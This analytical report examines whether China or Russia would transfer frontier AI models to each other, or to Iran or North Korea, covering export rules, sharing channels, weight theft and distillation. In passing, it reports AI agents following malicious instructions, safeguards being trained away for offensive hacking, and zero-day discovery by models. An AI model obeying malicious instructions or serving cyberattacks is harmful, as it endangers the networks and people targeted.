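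- It plans at least 20 steps deep or runs at least ten agents at once.
- It controls at least ten units and makes complex decisions within 200 milliseconds.
- It beats 90 percent of humans in standard competitive games.

Rong Zhihui regards this second set of conditions as a control on advanced defence technology, though it could also cover the software that runs computer opponents in video games. The conditions resemble what a program would need to do to coordinate a drone swarm. If Chinese engineers built such a program for the joint munitions that Li Rong of the Academy of Military Sciences proposed to Russia, the draft could forbid them to export it. But the phrase about defence may refer only to systems that China's own forces use. A simple program that recognises tanks would probably not meet these conditions.

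The draft would also ban exports of AI technology that writes and alters malware, and restrict exports of AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether these two entries would cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking, such as Kimi K3.

The draft would also restrict advanced AI chip designs and technology for linking and managing clusters of 10,000 or more chips. It would not restrict products made with that technology. Sberbank could therefore still buy finished Huawei chips for GigaChat, but Huawei would need permission to license the design to a Russian company.

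### Why hosted access is not an export

The controls depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. It doesn't leave when customers use hosted access, because only questions and answers cross the border. An API is a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The table shows how the Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson expects the rules to work once they take effect.

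| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Provides a light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model for the first time | Near-automatic licence |
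| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Near-automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Transfers a banned technology abroad | Forbidden |

The draft therefore protects Chinese technology better than it prevents misuse. A Russian hacker who rented a Chinese model could use it in an attack without anyone exporting anything. The American order in June, by contrast, tried to stop foreigners from using the models at all.

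The draft would make publishing a model for everyone easier than licensing it to a single foreign customer. This makes sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep the benefits of openness while stopping foreign companies from buying up Chinese technology.

The case of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents, supports this reading. Manus moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered them to undo the deal. According to Rong Zhihui, the case pushed the government towards the new controls, which explicitly treat a change to foreign ownership as an export. Beijing thus had a more immediate concern about a sale to an American company than about a transfer to Russia.

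### How registration works

The registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company has to register before it sells a listed technology to a foreign recipient, licenses it for use abroad, or passes into foreign ownership or control. Exports already under way also require registration, and the ministry can extend the requirement to other cases.

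The company first decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then enters its own details and the recipient's on a government website, along with the destination country, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The ministry does not mention a review or a waiting period. On paper, the company is only informing the government, although ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the result an "approval".

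DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese developer, completed this process within about a week. The evidence for MiniMax is stronger because the company itself told the Hong Kong stock exchange. Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that the registration covers publishing and licensing some recent models and some that MiniMax expects to release. For DeepSeek, the main source is Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), which does not name the models.

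The CCTV account was trying to calm fears that China was closing itself off, so it had reason to publicise two quick successes. It also quoted two lawyers who had joined discussions of the draft. They said officials had adopted many of the companies' suggestions and that companies now wanted clearer instructions. Work on the draft had begun in the first half of the year, which is consistent with Reuters' report about the July talks.

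Some in the industry welcomed the process. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told Cailian Press (财联社) that small companies used to have to guess what was legal and often held back (*DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026). A brokerage analyst expected the working procedure to make foreign customers trust Chinese models more.

Registration gives Beijing much more information about a private transfer than about an open release, because a company can name the one customer it licenses weights to, as it is required to do, but cannot list everyone who will download weights it publishes. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the system would eventually help regulators identify and cut off individual transfers that threaten national security. Regulators could do this with a private contract with a Russian buyer, but not with weights that are already online.

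### Are the rules final, and is any country exempt?

The bans and licence requirements were still a draft when the public comment period ended on 15 November 2026. It is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted them or changed the thresholds in response to comments. Registration could begin before the rules were final.

The revision exempts no country by name, and the ministry's spokesperson said it was not aimed at any particular country or company. China would do more to ease and support exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need to build their AI skills, share technology or develop common rules. In May 2026, Russia welcomed China's plan for the organisation. If Russia is a member, some joint projects could become easier, but the spokesperson did not promise members access to unpublished weights.

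Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's draft, which sorts technologies, with American plans that sorted countries into groups. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have controlled chips and the weights of advanced closed models partly by destination, but withdrew it before it took effect.

The difference may be smaller in practice. Chinese companies already have to state the destination and intended use when they register, so officials who later decide on licences could favour one country over another without publishing a list. Officials can also single out buyers in other ways, such as July's ban on supplying dual-use goods to named European organisations.

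### Three Russian cases

If a Russian bank used hosted access, sending its questions to a model in China, the Chinese supplier would not have to register or apply for a licence, even if the model was above all three thresholds. The bank would still have to find a way to pay. If the bank wanted to run a closed model such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 on its own servers, the developer would have to register the export now and would need a licence once the draft took effect.

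A Russian company needs no permission from Beijing to run a registered open-weight model. The developer was responsible for any registration, and China's export controls don't cover the published weights. Those controls therefore don't stop the company from installing the model on a closed network, training it further on Russian data or passing it to a customer in the arms industry. Beijing could still hurt such a company by stopping the publication of later versions.

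In the third case, a Russian ministry asks a Chinese developer for unpublished weights. The new rules cover this kind of private transfer most clearly. If the model was on the draft list, the developer would already have to register the deal and name the ministry, the intended use and the price. Under the final rules, the developer would probably need a licence. If the model was trained on core data, or was a high-performance agent built for defence, the export would be illegal.

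The same ministry might have less trouble obtaining a smaller model. If the model met none of the thresholds and its training data were not sensitive, the developer could probably sell it under these rules. Military AI often needs only modest models, as the V2U drone shows, so controls on the largest ones would not block every useful transfer.

The rules also would not stop a transfer that China's leaders wanted. Export law binds companies, but the ministries that issue licences and write the catalogue answer to those leaders, who could approve a licence, change an entry or arrange a secret transfer between the two armed forces. A rule against exporting model weights would mainly prevent a developer from making its own deal with Moscow and give Beijing a polite reason to refuse a request. The draft does not show whether Beijing would make an exception for Russia, which is a political decision.

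### How Russia's AI industry reacted

AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026) quotes Vedyakhin, of Sberbank, as saying that any country with cutting-edge AI will sooner or later ask how to protect it. He did not expect Russia to lose Chinese models completely, but thought that access might become more regulated. He was speaking on 21 July, two weeks after Reuters revealed the talks and almost three months before the draft appeared.

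The October draft fits that prediction fairly well. It would require paperwork and possibly licences for private transfers, but Russian companies could still use hosted services and download published models. But Vedyakhin was speaking to a Chinese news outlet at a conference in China, so he had reason to be tactful about his hosts' plans.

He was less convincing when he presented the Alliance's language models as independent of foreign suppliers. The Alliance's article cites T-Bank's T-pro models as evidence of Russia's progress, but T-pro 2.0 is adapted from Alibaba's Qwen.

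## Would China or Russia give the other a frontier model?

China and Russia probably would not give each other a frontier model in present circumstances. No public report in English or Russian describes either country privately giving the other the weights of an advanced AI model. China has little reason to do so, because it can give Russia help that it could later stop, and because Chinese developers already publish models good enough for most Russian purposes. Russia has no frontier model of its own and could offer China one only by stealing it from an American laboratory.

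### What outsiders know

The lack of reports of a transfer is weak evidence that none has happened, since two governments could copy a model file without anyone noticing. Bryanski's *Russia's Sberbank plans joint AI research with China as DeepSeek leaps forward* reported in February 2025 that the two countries had long talked about cooperating on AI, including for military purposes, but that outsiders knew little about how far this went.

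The closest reported case to a frontier model transfer involves drones. In June 2025, Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service said that Chinese companies were supplying Russia with AI software as well as hardware for its drones, according to T2COM's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025). T2COM doesn't identify the software. A program that guides a drone is much smaller than a frontier model, and sharing it gives away much less.

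Analysts have written little directly about whether China or Russia would give the other a model's weights. The closest forecast is in *Has the China-Russia Partnership Peaked?* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS. The paper expects distrust to keep limiting defence cooperation, because neither country wants to give the other sensitive technology that could harm its own relative advantage. Oxus Society's *Coordination without Commitment* also sees lasting limits on how closely China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can work together. The joint air defence project appears to be an exception to the reluctance ICDS describes, but Russia entered it as the weaker partner.

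### Four ways to share a model

China could help Russia through published weights, hosted access, a model on Chinese-controlled servers inside Russia, or a private transfer. Russia already uses the first two.

| Channel | What Russia gains | What China can withdraw | Who could copy the model | What Russia must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | A model it can run and modify in secret, though everyone else gets it too | Only later versions | Anyone | Chips, and engineers to run and adapt the model |
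| Hosted access | Answers from the model, even an unreleased one | Everything, at once | Only the developer's staff, or someone who hacks the developer | Almost no compute; staff who can use the model |
| Chinese-controlled servers in Russia | Answers from the model, without sending data abroad | Updates, repairs and perhaps the keys that unlock the weights | The Chinese operators, and Russians who break into the machines | A building, electricity and guards; China brings the chips and engineers |
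| Private transfer | Full control of a model that others lack | Only later versions and technical help | Any Russian with access to the file, and anyone who hacks them | Chips, skilled engineers and tight security |

A private transfer would give Russia the most and leave China with the least control. The compute Russia would need depends on the model's size. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), an article by China's state news agency Xinhua. At four bits per parameter, its weights would fill 1,400 gigabytes, so Russia would need at least 18 Nvidia H100s to hold them. In practice, GigaChat 4 needs nearly twice its theoretical minimum number of chips, which suggests that Russia would need about 32 H100s to run one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3.

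A Russian intelligence agency could probably find 32 chips, but running many copies of a model at once would be much harder. For that, hosted access would help Russia more than the model file would, though China would have to give up some of its own scarce chips. DeepSeek already uses Huawei chips to answer customers' queries, and Lawfare notes that Chinese companies cannot make as many chips as Nvidia.

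### A request from Russian hackers

Suppose a Russian military hacking unit wants to break into Ukrainian government networks and asks Beijing for an unreleased Chinese model that is unusually good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws a program's maker does not yet know about).

The unit can already download published Chinese models. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, judges that these can contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, and reports that AI agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The unit would therefore be asking mainly for greater skill, because the models available to it already do much of what hackers tell them.

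If the developer published the new model's weights, the Russian unit could run it on a closed network. But Ukrainian and American defenders could download it the same day and use it to find and fix the flaws the unit hoped to exploit. Publication would also put Chinese networks at risk. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a scenario in which Zhipu publishes a model that turns out to find zero-day vulnerabilities as well as Anthropic's Mythos does, and security specialists rush to warn laboratories and officials in both the United States and China. Beijing would hardly accept that risk just to help one Russian unit.

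The developer could instead host the model and give the unit an account. The hackers would upload the software they wanted to examine, and the model would return a list of possible flaws. China could watch every request, refuse some of them and close the account in the middle of an operation.

The Russians would have good reason to dislike this arrangement. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support the country's intelligence work, as Remler points out, so the unit would have to assume that Chinese intelligence could read its requests. It could hide its targets by asking only about widely used software. But China would still learn about every flaw the model found, and could use it first. Once somebody exploits a flaw, defenders may notice and repair it, so sharing a zero-day makes it less valuable.

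Russian soldiers also lost a foreign service in early 2026, when Starlink cut off unregistered users in Ukraine and disabled the terminals they had been using. The Insider reports that Chinese experts have since helped build a network that gives Russian troops at the front internet access. Civilian programmers had a similar experience in 2022, when Microsoft, Oracle and SAP left Russia within months. According to The Russia Program, sudden disconnection is now Russian developers' main fear about Western tools. Russian users of a model that runs in China would face the same risk of being cut off.

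China could send sealed servers to a Russian data centre, with Chinese engineers to run them. The Russian unit using the servers would keep its files in Russia, and China's draft export rules would be fairly lenient towards a Chinese company's own cloud abroad.

This compromise would suit neither side well. Russia would have Chinese engineers working beside one of its most secret units, and China would be leaving its weights in a building that Russian security services could enter at any time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that protects weights even from people with physical access to the machine, but it calls defending weights against the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Russian intelligence would be such an attacker, and it would have physical access to the servers.

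A civilian version of this arrangement would have further problems. A model on Chinese-owned premises would not qualify as "sovereign" or "national" under Russia's AI law. Kiselev adds that no global company wants to give Russian state agencies access to its own data or its clients'.

**Private transfer.** With its own copy of the weights, the unit could train away the model's safeguards, adapt it to Ukrainian systems and use it without Chinese observers. Beijing would not know what the unit attacked with it. If the target were a European hospital or a Chinese company, Beijing could only complain and withhold the next version.

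The developer might object to giving away its best model, but it probably couldn't stop a determined government. Remler notes that Chinese rules from 2023 give the authorities access to model parameters. The decision would then belong to China's leaders.

Beijing has an easier option than any of these. Chinese intelligence could run the model itself, find the flaws and tell Russia about a few of them. Russia could then get a working attack without access to the model, and China could decide each time whether to help. China has reportedly done something similar with satellites. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites reports that China supplied Russia with images for tracking Ukrainian targets and guiding missile strikes.

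### Why China might do it anyway

China's most serious reason to give Russia a frontier model would be to save Russia from defeat. China's foreign minister reportedly said that Beijing could not accept a Russian loss. If he meant it, China might eventually take risks that it now avoids.

But a Russia close to defeat would need more missile fuel, machinery, money and soldiers long before it needed a better language model. ICDS cites Ukrainian claims that in 2024 China supplied 70 percent of Russia's imports of ammonium perchlorate, an essential ingredient of missile fuel, and that Chinese machinery helped one plant build more Iskander missiles. China may also want to limit its help. ICDS sees no sign that Beijing wants Russia to win outright, since a complete victory could destabilise Europe and hurt Chinese trade.

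Combat data is a better reason for China to give Russia a frontier model, because China cannot produce that data itself. But the exchange Li Rong proposed was about loitering munitions, which need compact recognition software, so it would make sense for China to trade that software for the data. The Commission also cites reports that Russia may already be sharing data on how Western weapons perform. If so, China is getting at least some of what it wants without handing over a frontier model.

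China could also hope that better Russian hackers would force the United States to spend more effort on protecting its own networks and Europe, and less on Asia. This would only work if nobody traced the help back to China, because investigators who found a Chinese model behind a major attack would turn their attention to Beijing. T2COM also finds that the two countries have different time horizons. Russia wants AI for immediate advantages in Ukraine, while China wants to catch up with the United States worldwide. A Russian commander would be tempted to use a secret model immediately and widely, even if that exposed it.

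### Why it would probably refuse

The simplest reason to doubt that China would give Russia a frontier model is that Russia can get most of what it needs for free. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came third on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's. Its developer published the weights 11 days after announcing the model. If China had privately given Russia the model when it was announced, Russia would have had it 11 days before the public, or somewhat longer if the transfer had happened before the announcement.

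*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that once somebody has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Russia can therefore wait for many capabilities to become cheap. Hacking is the main exception, because a few weeks' head start may be enough to find and use a flaw before defenders fix it.

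In public, Russian officials seem content with open models. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, told reporters in July that Russia's GigaChat and the Chinese models were open to all humanity, unlike Western technology. He was leading a delegation to an AI conference in Shanghai, so he was unlikely to criticize his hosts.

China might help Russia more by sharing its experience of running AI on a mixture of different chips than by providing a better model. A report by the Valdai Club, a Moscow discussion forum close to the Kremlin, argues that this experience could help Russian developers get more out of the few chips they have, and that Russians could in return help Chinese companies sell AI products in other former Soviet countries (Sputnik, December 2026). Such a deal would ease Russia's chip shortage, which is its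 worst, at little risk to China.

China would also lose leverage. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Chinese companies give away model weights but keep customers dependent by selling cloud services and other products around them. A private transfer to a closed Russian network would create less of this dependence. Beijing could still withhold later versions, but Russia would not feel the effect for months.

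Russia might resell the model or pass it to another partner, but it might also fail to protect it. The Commission notes that a hacktivist group called Black Moon obtained documents on Russia's deal to train and equip Chinese paratroopers. If Russia could not keep a contract with the Chinese armed forces secret, China has reason to doubt that Russia could protect a model that American intelligence agencies would want.

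A Russian copy would let outsiders study China's best system too. They could work out its design from the weights and test it for as long as they liked, looking for inputs that make it fail. Those inputs might then work against Chinese military systems built on the same model. But the weights alone would not give Russia most of what it would need to build the next model. RAND distinguishes weights from the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

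Sanctions matter most for the developer. According to Sharma, the US government is reportedly considering putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. A proven transfer to Russian intelligence would make a listing almost certain. The threat would weaken if Washington blacklisted these companies anyway, since they would then have less to lose.

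These objections are much stronger than the arguments for a transfer. China could achieve every aim that a transfer might serve while giving less away. It could supply parts and missile fuel to prevent a Russian defeat, trade drone software for combat data, and share information about software flaws to trouble the United States. The weakest point in this reasoning is that nobody outside China knows how good its unpublished models are. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that China might privately have models that are "really, really good". He offered no evidence, and China's shortage of chips makes a large hidden lead unlikely. But if he is right, Russia would have much more to gain from a private transfer than it appears from the published models, and China would have more to protect.

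### If Russia or China stole an American model

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) divides states into those that produce frontier models, in practice the United States and China, and those that depend on them. Russia belongs to the second group, so the only frontier model it could realistically give China is a stolen American one.

If Russia stole a frontier model, its shortage of compute would keep it from using the model fully. China has far more chips and could also learn more from the model. The weights would therefore be worth more to China than to Russia, which would usually give Russia a good reason to sell them.

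If Russia sold China a frontier model, the best thing it could ask for in return would be chips. The sale would be awkward because China would want proof that the model was genuine, and Russia couldn't take the file back once China had a copy. Russia could prove the model was genuine by running it on its own computers and letting Chinese engineers send it questions, and it could demand the chips before handing over the file. It would also have to hurry, since China might steal the same model itself, and a new American release could make the model much less valuable within months.

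If Russia stole a frontier model from an American company, giving it to China for nothing would make sense only as a favour to a supplier Russia can't do without. Hiding it would make sense if Russia planned an important cyber operation, because each additional person who knew of the theft would make discovery more likely. Once the company found out, it could warn defenders about what the model can do.

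Russia might even publish the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that putting dangerous weights online may be a greater threat than their theft by a rival superpower, because nobody could take them back and terrorists could use them too. Publication would hurt American companies, and Russia has no AI lead to lose. But Ukraine would also get the model, and China would have no reason to pay for it.

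China would have much stronger reasons to keep quiet about a stolen model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* predicts that China would use stolen models for military purposes and for hacking, including finding zero-day vulnerabilities. It also mentions internal models that American companies design to automate AI research or produce training data, which could help Chinese developers build their own next generation. All of these uses work best while the victim suspects nothing. Telling Russia would create another way for the secret to leak, and Russia has little to offer that would be worth the risk.

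David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios, so stealing the weights of a model already on sale could not save China much more time than that. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", which seems too high an estimate for such a model. Unreleased models might be further ahead, and a thief who also took the training methods would gain more.

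The documented cases fall short of stealing a frontier model's weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Most recent American accusations are about distillation, which does not involve taking the weights.

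### How distillation differs from theft

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate the teacher's answers. The method is common and often legitimate. T-Bank used it to train T-pro 2.0 on answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose weights anyone may download.

The dispute is about distilling closed American models without permission. Just Security describes campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts and hidden infrastructure to get around the American companies' defences. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, of such campaigns since late 2024 and lists the American models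 each one targeted. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core" of these companies' AI development strategy.

Stolen weights and distillation give the taker quite different things:

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| How the taker gets in | By breaking into the developer's computers or recruiting an insider | By asking the model questions through ordinary or fraudulent accounts |
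| What the taker gets | An exact copy that works immediately | Answers, which can teach another model some of the same skills |
| What the taker needs afterwards | Chips to run the model | A good model of its own, and chips to train it further |
| What the victim can do | Nothing about the copy | Close accounts, limit questions and watch for suspicious patterns |

CNAS (2026) points out that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their models' weights from hackers and insiders, but that distillation bypasses this protection.

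The agencies' word "core" may overstate how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model. The benefit, it says, probably depends on which skill is copied and which laboratory copies it. A weak developer would build a worse model than a strong one from the same answers.

If the American accusations are right, distillation has already given Russia some of the capabilities of American models indirectly. Chinese companies trained their own models on the outputs of American ones and published the weights, which Russian companies then downloaded. This required neither a Russian break-in at an American laboratory nor Beijing's approval of a transfer to Russia.

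Russia could also distil a Chinese model through hosted access alone, by training its own model on the Chinese model's answers. This weakens one advantage of hosted access for China, because Russia would keep the answers it had saved even if China closed the account. However, Russia would need a lot of answers, and a developer that monitored its traffic would probably notice.

### What would change the answer

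A war over Taiwan would do the most to make China willing to share a frontier model with Russia, because the threat of sanctions would no longer deter Beijing. Russian cyberattacks on American bases, ports and satellites would also become directly useful to China. ICDS doubts that Moscow would want to be drawn into such a war, and so rules out a formal alliance. But Russia could help with hacking without sending soldiers. China might then give Russia a model adapted to hacking, perhaps running on Russian computers in case American attacks interrupted service from Chinese data centres. China would probably still withhold the systems its own forces relied on.

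If Russia began to collapse, China would have the strongest incentive to help while the Russian government was losing but still controlled the country. If the state were breaking up, any model weights in Russian hands could be sold to anyone willing to pay, and Beijing would be more likely to try to recover them than to send new ones.

A wider Chinese lead would make some transfers easier. Russia used to sell China good fighters while keeping better ones for itself, and a country far ahead in AI could likewise give away last year's model without much risk, though it would guard its newest one even more carefully. China does not look close to such a lead. Liu reports in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated in January that a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking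 the American leaders within three to five years.

The most likely change in the near future is that Chinese developers stop publishing their best models, which could happen if Beijing adopts the stricter limits on foreign access that officials discussed in the summer. Russia would then have to ask for models it now downloads for free. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, presented such limits as good news, saying they would speed up the development of Russian models. That is hard to believe while so many of those models start from Chinese weights. Beijing would probably offer Russia hosted access, because a government that had just closed its models to the world would have little reason to send the weights to Moscow.

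### What an outsider could see

A transfer of weights might leave traces in what Russia did with them. None of the signs below would be proof by itself.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many Huawei AI servers arrive at a Russian state data centre, followed by Chinese engineers | Chinese-controlled servers, or help with running a transferred model | An ordinary sale, such as the one Sberbank wants |
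| A Russian model suddenly becomes much better than the country's compute can explain | A private transfer or stolen weights | The developer adapted a published Chinese model |
| Russian malware sends its questions to a model in China | Hosted access | The hackers rented an ordinary account under a false name |
| Russian and Chinese hackers start using the same unknown flaw at about the same time | A shared model, or shared results | One group copied the other |
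| Washington sanctions a Chinese developer for supplying Russian intelligence | Secret evidence of help | A political decision based on weak evidence |

Investigators have already used several of these methods. The LAMEHUG case showed that captured malware can reveal which model it calls. Journalists used flight records to follow Chinese and Russian weapons negotiators, and they could follow AI engineers in the same way.

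The best evidence of a transfer would come from the model itself. How it divides words into tokens, how its layers are arranged and what odd mistakes it makes all help to identify its origin. Its weights would be stronger evidence, because two separately trained models would not have nearly identical weights. But an investigator would need both sets of weights to compare them. If Russia had received an unpublished Chinese model, outsiders might have to obtain the Russian copy and then wait for the Chinese developer to release its own.

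## Would Iran or North Korea be given one?

Neither China nor Russia is likely to give Iran or North Korea a frontier model, and there is no public evidence that either has offered one. Since 2022 they have mostly provided ordinary military help, such as satellite images, drone parts and experience in mass-producing drones. Any AI involved has been compact software that steers a drone or recognises a target. Iran and North Korea can already download Chinese open-weight models, and some of their operators have used hosted American AI services under false identities.

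Iran has needed more help since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked it. An April ceasefire did not end the war. In late September, Washington sanctioned 13 more people and organisations, some based in Russia and China, for helping Iran obtain weapons, according to Shalal's *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (2026). North Korea is in a stronger position because Russia needs its soldiers, weapons and workers.

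| Supplier and recipient | Most advanced help reported since 2022 | What the recipient gave | What it wanted but is not known to have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| China to Iran | A spy satellite and the ground stations to run it | About $36.6 million | Long-range air defences |
| Russia to Iran | Targeting data and parts for improved attack drones | Drones, their design and help with producing them | Su-35 fighters, jet-powered Geran drones |
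| Russia to North Korea | Drone production know-how, possibly missile and jet-drone technology | Troops, weapons and workers | Unknown |
| China to North Korea | Possibly AI-based border surveillance | Unknown | Unknown |

### A Chinese satellite for Iran

According to leaked Iranian documents seen by the Financial Times, the Aerospace Force of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs Iran's missiles and drones, agreed in September 2024 to pay about 250 million yuan for control of a Chinese satellite called TEE-01B. The Irish Times also published the investigation, as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026).

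The Chinese satellite TEE-01B photographs the ground at a resolution of about half a metre, compared with about five metres for Iran's best military satellite. A refuelling plane 40 metres long is therefore about 80 pixels long in TEE-01B's images but only eight in the Iranian satellite's, which is too few for an analyst or a recognition program to identify an aircraft.

The satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026, around the time of a strike that damaged five American refuelling planes. The French research institute Ifri (2026) writes that the images helped Iran choose targets and assess the damage afterwards. It names Chang Guang as the satellite's maker, while the Financial Times names Earth Eye, another Chinese company.

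Beijing dismissed the story as untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. In May the US government sanctioned both companies. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* accuses Earth Eye of giving Iran images during the war, and VOA, the US government's broadcaster, says Chang Guang collected images of military sites to support Iranian requests. The United States is fighting Iran and has published little of its evidence, but its accusations are consistent with the leaked documents.

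Chinese images may also have helped Iran later in the war. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Iran obtained pictures of a base in Jordan before a missile attack killed three American soldiers there on 17 July. The US officials cited by the Journal did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. A White House official said that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets. That is hard to reconcile with the other officials' account, though the White House had reason to play the matter down before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi.

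The satellite contract is the closest precedent for hosted access to an AI model. The IRGC controls the satellite through ground stations and software from Emposat, a Beijing company that could in principle cut off the service. Using a private company also makes it easier for the Chinese government to deny responsibility. A former Western intelligence official told the Financial Times that no Chinese company could launch a satellite without official approval. That is probably true, but the officials who approved the launch may not have known who the customer was. If China ever helped Iran with a powerful model, it would more likely do so by renting out access through a little-known company than by handing over the weights.

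### Navigation that needs no permission

Iran became interested in China's BeiDou satellite navigation system after disruptions to GPS, the American equivalent, during its June 2025 war with Israel, according to ISW (2025). Iran's government caused some of the disruption itself by jamming GPS inside the country.

In *Iran relies on Chinese and Russian tech to give drones 'pinpoint accuracy'* (Harding, 2026), defence analysts and officials credit Chinese and Russian guidance chips for the improved accuracy of Iranian drones and missiles. Anyone can use BeiDou's civilian signals with a commercial chip, so finding such chips in Iranian weapons doesn't show that Beijing approved. Access to the encrypted military signals would be better evidence of approval. Todd Humphreys, a navigation expert quoted in *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China's BeiDou is "Unjammable"* (UT Austin Radionavigation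 Laboratory, 2026), would not be surprised if Iranian weapons used BeiDou, but would be more surprised if Iran had the military codes. He also rejects the claim that the military signal can't be jammed.

There is less evidence of Chinese help with AI itself. T2COM mentions partnerships between Chinese manufacturers and Iranian drone units that use AI, but does not name any of them.

### How the Shahed came back to Iran

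Iran first sent Shahed attack drones to Russia in August 2022, and Russia then produced its own version, the Geran. *From Shahed to Geran* (CSIS, 2026) attributes Russia's success with the drone to how quickly Russia modifies it. Russian engineers test a modification in combat and, within weeks, drop it if it fails or put it into production if it works.

In June 2025 Ukrainian specialists found a jet-powered Shahed with an AI computer that could navigate despite jamming. T2COM regards AI-enhanced Shaheds as Iran's most visible AI contribution to Russia, but it is unclear which country contributed most to the drone's AI. Ukrainian intelligence documented an Nvidia module in a Russian-built Shahed, and because the module is a commercial product, Russian engineers could have added it without Iranian help.

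Russia now has a better version of Iran's Shahed drone. The Geran-5, which Russia reportedly first used in January 2026, flies at up to 600 km/h, carries a 90-kilogram warhead, and has thermal cameras and AI target recognition. The original Geran-1 flies at about 185 km/h with a warhead of up to 20 kilograms and fairly basic guidance. Western security officials and a person close to the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Iran asked Moscow for advanced Gerans this year. Ynet's summary of that report, *Iran seeks Russia's jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones* (2026), does not mention any delivery.

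If Russia agreed, Iran could receive recognition software that Russian engineers had improved through use in combat. Some of it might be useful immediately, because Ukraine and American forces in the Gulf region both use Patriot air defence batteries. For other targets, such as American refuelling planes, Iran would need to retrain the software on its own images. Satellite images taken from directly overhead would not show those targets from the angle that a diving drone's camera would.

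### The Russian plan to aid Iran

In May 2026 The Economist reported on a leaked ten-page proposal from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for helping Iran resist an American ground operation in the Gulf. Small Wars Journal's *Russia's Secret Playbook for Iran* (2026) summarises its three parts:

- Russia would supply 5,000 drones that an operator steers through a long optical fibre. Because these drones don't depend on a radio signal, an enemy cannot jam the connection.
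- Russia would also supply longer-range drones with Starlink terminals. The planners expected the company to cut off access eventually, but thought the damage done before then would be worth it.
- Russia would train drone operators, recruiting them from Iran's estimated 10,000 students at Russian universities, from Tajik speakers and from Syrian Alawites with ties to the GRU.

The Economist could not authenticate the document. Even if it is genuine, it shows only what one agency suggested. The plan also relies little on AI. A human controls a fibre-optic drone through a cable, so it can avoid jamming without the autonomy of a drone such as the V2U. Fibre is simpler for an army that needs results within weeks, because it does not require training software on the right targets.

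### What Russia delivered during the war

The strongest evidence of Russian aid to Iran is for intelligence sharing. The Middle East Institute (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that Russia was helping Iran. It also relays Ukraine's claim that Russian satellites photographed bases in Turkey, Qatar and the Indian Ocean that Iran later attacked. Russia could provide this kind of help by sharing images, without handing over a satellite.

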